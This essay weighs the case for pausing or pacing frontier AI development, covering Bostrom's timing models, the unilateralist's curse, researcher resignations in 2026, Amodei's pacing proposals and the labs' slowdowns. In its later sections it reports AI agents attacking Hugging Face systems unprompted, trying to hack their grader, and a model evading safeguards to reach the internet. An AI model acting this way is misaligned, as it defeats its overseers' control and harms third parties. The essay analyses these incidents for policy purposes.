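Other medical advances would mean fewer deaths while waiting for AGI. In the same five-year example, if the death rate fell to its post-AGI level before deployment, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, which is a gap in a paper about timing. By his reasoning, the more someone expects today's AI to improve medicine soon, the longer they should be willing to wait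 for AGI.

The argument also faces more basic objections. Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Read that way, the simplest rule would justify killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters. The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation for herself, whereas an AI company would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom also recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. It is hard to see why a company should settle that conflict alone.

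Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper that way whatever its caveats. The reply was that a view that counts only existing people may be one part of a more complicated morality, and is worth working out separately. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

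However, he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight. A temporary moratorium could become permanent. Unused chips and methods could also pile up and make progress jump afterwards. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but they are probably a better argument against a badly designed slowdown than the 97% figure.

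One of Bostrom's results even favours a kind of permission. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date is no longer fixed. Developers launch early if the tests go well and hold back if they go badly. The tests are valuable only if whoever is in charge is willing and able to act on a failure. This arrangement is close to a licence for deployment, though the result doesn't settle who should issue one.

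### If future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), because he counted people who don't exist yet. He argued that if civilization could eventually spread across many galaxies, every year of delay would waste resources that could have supported a vast number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

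The two papers answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The earlier one noted that speed would matter more if only existing people counted, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, records the same point. Suppose, for example, that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If only people alive now count, and all their years count equally, the best delay is eight months. If the whole future counts, and each year of delay means losing a billionth of it, the best delay is about 160 years.

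That longer figure assumes that nothing else destroys civilization in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best delay would fall to about 29 years, with a risk of nearly 1% remaining at launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes this kind of comparison, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they are the ones deciding.

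Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's basic model recommends, provided that waiting lowers the risk. They can think this without giving future people full weight. That matters because critics have a serious objection to counting future people: there could be so many that eight billion living people would hardly matter.

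### Would permission protect the incumbents?

Some opponents worry less about lost time than about who would benefit from the rules. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Chilson (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the best way to increase competition in AI was to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. When the leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, critics said that a slowdown could consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026).

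A company that spends billions on training can easily afford a licence that costs $20 million in testing and legal fees, but that expense would ruin a start-up that has raised $30 million. The large company also has staff who can help officials write the rules.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this distrust of the companies. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for pacing. Yet Karpf favours more regulation and objects to letting the industry police itself. Distrust of the companies is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it supports having an independent regulator at least as well as it supports having no regulator.

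The absence of rules would not keep the field open to small companies either. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the industry seems likely to become less competitive anyway, because the supply chain and the cost of ever larger models favour established companies. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubts that the investors' concern for small companies was sincere, given Andreessen's years on the board of Meta. The investors' argument could still be right even if their concern was insincere.

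The strength of this objection depends heavily on the type of restraint. A freeze that holds every company at its present level preserves the leaders' advantage. A limit on how capable any model may be lets smaller companies catch up until they reach that limit. Rules that apply only above a large amount of compute, like the European threshold, exempt most start-ups. Concentrated power is a harder problem for licensing, because a government that decides who may build AGI could favour its friends or reserve the technology for itself.

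### "Slow down, but don't ask us"

Senior figures in the Trump administration have mostly favored developing AI quickly. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Rivalry with China is a large part of the reason.

In September 2026, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks had been the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He said that if the companies wanted to avoid building superintelligence, the simplest course was "for you to agree not to build it". Bolt (2026) wrote in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that they didn't need Washington's permission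 to slow down. But Sacks rejected an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Sacks is right that a company that thinks its work is too dangerous can stop. His advice to "agree" is less straightforward, because agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a central target of antitrust law. Without some assurance from the government, each company can safely decide only for itself.

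His alternative to approval is liability, under which developers build what they like and pay for the damage. The advantages are that no official has to predict which model will be dangerous, and that a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Constantin notes that the EU also chose strict liability, which doesn't require injured people to prove that the maker was careless, and which covers standalone software from 9 December 2026. But the EU combines it with the AI Act, so liability hasn't replaced regulation there.

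Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster costing fifty times its value threatens it no more than one that bankrupts it, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Governments could make developers insure against larger losses, but a developer that couldn't train a model without insurance would need an insurer's permission.

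## The case for individual refusal, and for deferring to others

People write the code that trains AI models, and any of them can refuse without waiting for a law. The usual reason for continuing is that refusing would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else. Philosophers discussed that excuse fifty years ago, mostly with weapons scientists in mind.

### George and the keener rival

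The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will push the research faster.

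If only results matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was probably the wrong answer, and he also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George's convictions become one more item to weigh against his rival's zeal. Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. A theory that requires George to drop his deepest commitments whenever doing so would produce better results alienates him from his own actions, and Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

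But Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and Williams thought Jim probably should. An engineer who would write the same training code as the next applicant, only less eagerly, is in George's position, while someone whose presence at a company would make a catastrophe less likely is closer to Jim's. If that person lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred thousand, they would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and it would be hard to turn the job down for the sake of integrity.

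Jonathan Glover's article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) distinguishes the excuse that someone else will do it from the excuse that one's own share is too small to matter. To test the second excuse, Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who makes training a tenth of a percent more efficient has contributed something, even if nobody could detect it in the finished model.

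That answer doesn't help if another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out. The villagers then lose their lunch either way.

### Would refusing do any good?

Someone who judges by results has to compare what happens if George takes the job with what happens if his replacement does. The older chemist overlooks what the rival would do if George took the job. The rival may join another weapons laboratory, and George will then have added a chemist to the field without removing one. Likewise, an engineer turned down by one AI company can apply to another. The next candidate may also be less able or take months to find, though how much this delays a company would have to be measured. The person who refuses can also spend those years on something else.

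George would also be paid for work he hoped would go slowly. An AI researcher who joined a training team to slow its work would be deceiving the rest of the team. Most people who defend taking jobs at frontier companies have a more honest aim in mind, which is to do good safety research there.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives a reason to refuse that applies even if refusing wouldn't change the outcome. More than a thousand bombers took part in the raids on Dresden in February 1945, and the city would still have burned if any one crew had refused to fly. Kutz argued that each crew member was still accountable for the fire, because each intentionally took part in the joint attack. Criminal courts treat a getaway driver in much the same way, and the driver can't escape liability by showing that another driver was available.

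This explains why a refusal can be right even when it has no effect. But it applies only if the shared project is wrong, which many people at AI companies would deny. It is also about blame rather than safety, and the people at risk would presumably prefer a compromised researcher who lowers the danger to a blameless one who doesn't.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In early 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. He had misgivings from the start, but overcame them by reasoning that Germany might build a bomb and that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience.

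Rotblat had joined because he thought someone else would build the bomb, and he left when that turned out to be false. Few others seem to have reconsidered their original reasons for joining, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that the most common motive for staying was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped to end the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use the weapon.

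His departure did not visibly delay the first test, which took place about seven months later, in July 1945. It can't have persuaded many colleagues either, because he had agreed to say he was leaving out of worry for his wife, who was trapped in Poland. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped found and which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

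Staying and objecting didn't work any better at the time. Leo Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, stayed. He gathered about seventy signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but President Truman never saw it.

### The unilateralist's curse

George, Rotblat and Szilard all thought that the work, or its intended use, was wrong. People who are confident that their work is good may also have a reason to hold back, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus, and any of them could publish the result. Even if they all mean well, the one who most overrates the benefits of publishing will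 decide for everyone.

Suppose five groups could each carry out a harmful project. They study it separately, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all five recognize the harm is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any group may act alone, the project therefore goes ahead about 67% of the time. With twenty groups, it goes ahead about 99% of the time.

Requiring agreement changes this greatly. The table also shows what happens to a good project if each group has an 80% chance of recognizing it as good.

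| Groups that must agree | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | more than 99% |
| Two | 26% | 99% |
| Three | 6% | 94% |
| Four | 0.7% | 74% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

A simple majority prevents most of the harm and loses little of the good. Unanimity blocks two good projects out of three, because the most pessimistic group decides for everyone. People who want everyone's consent before AGI research proceeds would be choosing unanimity, the bottom row. That is the right choice only if a harmful project would do far more harm than a good one would do good, as people who fear extinction believe.

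The same numbers show why one confident group should wait. Suppose good and harmful projects are equally common. A group that studies a project and finds it good should then be 80% sure. If it learns that the other four groups found the project harmful, the odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 64 to 1 against, and it should be less than 2% sure. So when something looks valuable and easy but nobody has done it, other groups' restraint may be evidence of danger, provided they studied it and held back because they thought it harmful. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when they disagreed about whether to publish their results on nuclear fission.

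Bostrom, Sandberg and their co-author suggest several remedies. The groups can talk and share what they know. If they can't, each can discount its own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has often overestimated the prize. Or each can defer to a procedure such as a majority vote, even when its own judgement favours going ahead.

### Shared mistakes, and people who won't wait

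The table assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time they all rely on the same test, so all five reach the same verdict, and that this verdict is wrong 20% of the time. A harmful project then goes ahead 44% of the time if any group may act alone, and 13% if three must agree. The danger of acting alone is smaller than before, but requiring a majority now cuts it by 31 percentage points instead of 61. If the groups always share one verdict, a harmful project goes ahead 20% of the time under every rule, so asking colleagues doesn't reduce the risk.

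AI companies probably make many of the same mistakes. Their researchers read the same papers, move from one company to another, and often hold shares that gain value when AI advances. People who thought the work too dangerous are also less likely to have applied. If five frontier companies approved one another's plans, their approvals might be closer to one independent opinion than five. A researcher who wants an independent check on her judgement should ask people who would not profit from the work going ahead.

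The other difficulty is that some groups may refuse to defer. If two of the five follow the majority and three act as they please, the chance of a harmful project falls from 67% to 49%, so partial restraint still helps. But this assumes that the other three would stop if they saw the harm. If one of them would go ahead regardless of the evidence, the others' restraint prevents nothing. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when few people are able to act and all of them are careful, as with an unpublished idea that only a few researchers understand, and weaker when someone reckless has already joined the race.

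The case for deferring to others also applies to people who want to stop AI. An employee who secretly sabotaged a training run would be imposing one person's judgement on everyone else. Resigning doesn't do that, so it is a fairly safe way to act on a belief that might be mistaken.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a statement that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because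 nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His first-hand reports were mostly about the mood inside the companies, including executives who were more frightened in private than in the press.

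A colleague soon confirmed part of this in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed at the company, so the two men differ about what an employee should do, even though they agree about the danger.

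Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement to join the evaluation organization METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues in a position much like George's. They may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Benton chose to do safety work somewhere that doesn't build the models. He thinks the public won't demand restraint while only the companies can see what their newest systems do, since a company could lose control of its AI without anyone outside knowing.

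The next prominent departure was that of David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument, that the trial and error Sam Altman had defended "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. Robinson pointed to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

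Five days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create the deep learning methods behind today's AI, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) offers his own career as evidence, writing that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. He grants that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claims that America must win the race against China, or that one company must win it because only that company would behave morally. In his view, none of them is ready to build AI safely.

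Bengio's appeal is also a recruitment notice. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI that stays under human control, and he writes that it lacks time and "people like you". So he has an interest in the answer, but he is also offering another job in the same field, which George never had. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. A safety researcher with such an offer is choosing between two places to do similar work, so the excuse that refusing achieves nothing is much weaker.

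### The case for staying inside

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of working at a frontier company, though he agrees with much of the criticism. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains his decision to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build it yet. He writes that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do it anyway.

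Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as testing safety methods on the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and setting a standard for the industry. The AI industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that the main weakness of this thought experiment is that one must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any plan that relies on the company making large commercial sacrifices.

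Carlsmith doesn't think the choice to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company does more good than harm. As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever an organization is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular job can counteract that harm. He also considers the argument that Anthropic should shut down because a company should act as it would want every company in the race to act, and if all of them stopped, the race would end. He replies that some competitors' statements suggest they would continue whatever the others did, so Anthropic's choice wouldn't influence theirs.

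One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. The first reaction has some merit, since Carlsmith lists ways a company can distort an employee's judgement, including salary, shares and colleagues' views. His precautions were to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave, and to agree in advance that he could publish freely on anything except his own work there. These seem sensible, though a person taking such precautions can't easily tell whether they are working.

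People who favour staying can also point to what insiders have done. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak helped trace why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang coined the term "pacing", which was then used in a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. Outsiders could hardly have done the technical work. Insiders' influence on the company's decisions is harder to establish. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after the incident, but a public scandal had given it other reasons to pause.

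The same three people are also evidence for leaving, because OpenAI fired them. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell who is right about the leak, but either way, safety staff can do this work only as long as their employer allows it.

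Raymond Douglas makes a more limited criticism in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026). He accepts that a movement needs people inside the companies and people putting pressure on them from outside, but he thinks incentives draw too many inside. He says the largest funder of AI safety has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, junior researchers hesitate to criticize companies that might hire them, and some people apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at those companies. Much of this is personal impression, but if it is even roughly right, the next worried researcher would probably do more good outside.

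If every worried person leaves, however, dangerous launches can become more likely. Suppose a launch needs approval from three of five reviewers, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. Such a model would be approved about 6% of the time. If two reviewers resign and the company replaces them with people who approve everything, only one of the other three has to make a mistake, and the chance rises to 49%. This is a good reason for a reviewer to stay if her vote is binding, but a much weaker one if she can only write a report that the company is free to ignore.

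## The case for slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about a problem that none of them could solve individually by resigning or staying. They warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might want more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow all of them together.

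The signatories asked the US government to back an international project to build the technical methods and forms of governance still needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They didn't call for a pause, propose a speed, or say when to use these tools. People could therefore support the project without wanting to stop, which probably helped attract those who run the research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

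Some of them added comments, which differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that people must coordinate to slow in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

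### Why slow down now, and not in 2023?

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

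Outside researchers have found some evidence of the speed-up. Anthropic let researchers from METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI itself explained much of the change (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

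Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how training goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

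This argument seems right about experiments, and it resembles Bostrom's case for reaching AGI quickly and then deploying it slowly. It is less convincing about institutions. Governments can set up a regulator, negotiate with China or work out how to count chips without first seeing a capable model, and the July signatories were complaining that nobody had done this sort of work. The argument also needs a limit, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's, and someone could use the same reasoning to put off slowing down forever. Amodei would presumably answer that the danger is now close, which makes his forecast about the hijacked internet more important to the case than it first appears.

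### Three steps, and the Chinese limit

His plan has three steps, which he says needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banks already work under resident supervisors of this kind.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
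3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They matter for the rest of the plan because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to go slowly if nobody can check it.

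For the global step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

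Without China's participation, though, the plan may not provide the time Amodei wants. He accepts that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Using up that whole lead would gain them a year at most, the bottom of the range he had asked for. So either China has to slow down as well, or export controls on chips have to widen the lead.

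### What the other chief executives agreed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was slightly more reserved: "The details need working through, but the direction is correct."

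None of these statements commits a company to anything. Musk had signed the 2023 letter too, and founded xAI the same year. But Altman went further in other remarks reported by ABC News, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would have them as well. He also said that his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Parekh (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented, in the first part of *AI*, a newsletter series on the essays.

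### A draft law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh and Ortutay give the details:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess every frontier model when it starts to train the model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
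- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to accept what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

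In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh explains in the second part of *AI* (2026) that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh adds that the testing and threshold rules together come close to a licence to train, so the head of a leading AI company is asking for a stronger form of permission than the European Union, the United States or China requires.

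The waiting period requires no approval, so when it ends, the company may proceed whatever anyone has found. But it does limit how fast AI can improve itself. If each new model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds a year, however fast the models work. The rule would need a good definition of "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by moving ahead in many small steps. The company could presumably also keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

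The threshold rule depends on evidence that may not exist. If nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, a strict agency will refuse every application, which turns pacing into a moratorium, while a lenient one will approve nearly everything. The difference between Amodei's position and a halt therefore depends on what counts as enough evidence.

He insists that he doesn't want a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed advanced AI could be built safely.

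Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow. Parekh points out that the OpenAI proposal has no waiting period, no role for government and no enforcement. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

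### Carlsmith on brakes

The most careful treatment of the general idea is Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which predates both of Amodei's essays. Writing for himself rather than for Anthropic, Carlsmith asks when and how people should practise "capability restraint", his term for steering or holding back AI development when safety requires it. He thinks safe development needs this restraint, progress on safety itself, and the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be.

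He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time before they build the next one. In his view, someone who admits that this could happen but rejects all restraint is in effect saying that, in such a case, "our plan is to die".

A made-up example shows why this might call for pacing rather than one long pause. Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months, and its safety team needs six months for each. After a year, the team is six months behind. A six-month pause lets it catch up, but a year later it is six months behind again. Adding two months to every generation lets the team keep up. If AI then doubles the speed of development but not of safety research, the necessary delay grows from two months per generation to four. If AI doubles the speed of both, the delay shrinks to one month. Carlsmith therefore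 considers automated safety research very important, since human researchers are too few and too slow.

He thinks there is a strong case for developing the ability to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", even for people who don't yet want to slow down. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would use a lot of restraint as AI became more powerful, and would accept some delay in its benefits. In practice, he is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreements, although he notes that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they wanted something badly enough.

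Policymakers who want to slow AI development can control compute, because frontier AI needs a great many chips, which come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are harder to monitor. As they improve, developers can do more with whatever compute escapes the restrictions, so an agreement may weaken over time even if nobody finds a new way to cheat.

Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets development continue once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organize internationally, though it sounds more moderate. An international body that judges whether the next model is safe would probably have to see how the model works, and the participating countries might then learn one another's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith notes that countries give up less by sharing these secrets if spies can already steal them. Amodei's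 threshold rule is a form of green-lighting. It looks workable inside one country, where evaluators with company laptops can see the secrets and must keep them confidential, but it is much less clear who could do that job in both San Francisco and Beijing.

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A system that keeps most projects from advancing may leave a few governments, or a single central project, in charge of the most powerful technology there is. He also worries that democracies might unwisely give ground to authoritarian states, and that a badly timed slowdown could turn the public against safety measures without making anyone safer. Like Bostrom, he warns of an overhang, the unused compute and knowledge that could make progress jump when a slowdown ends.

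### What the companies have done

OpenAI was the first to slow down. It paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's own safety rules.

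Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model got around security safeguards in September and reached the internet without authorization. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

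During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out soon after, in November. On the day of the delay, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power.

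Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn and announced its other steps on 30 November. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work may continue.

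According to Parekh, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

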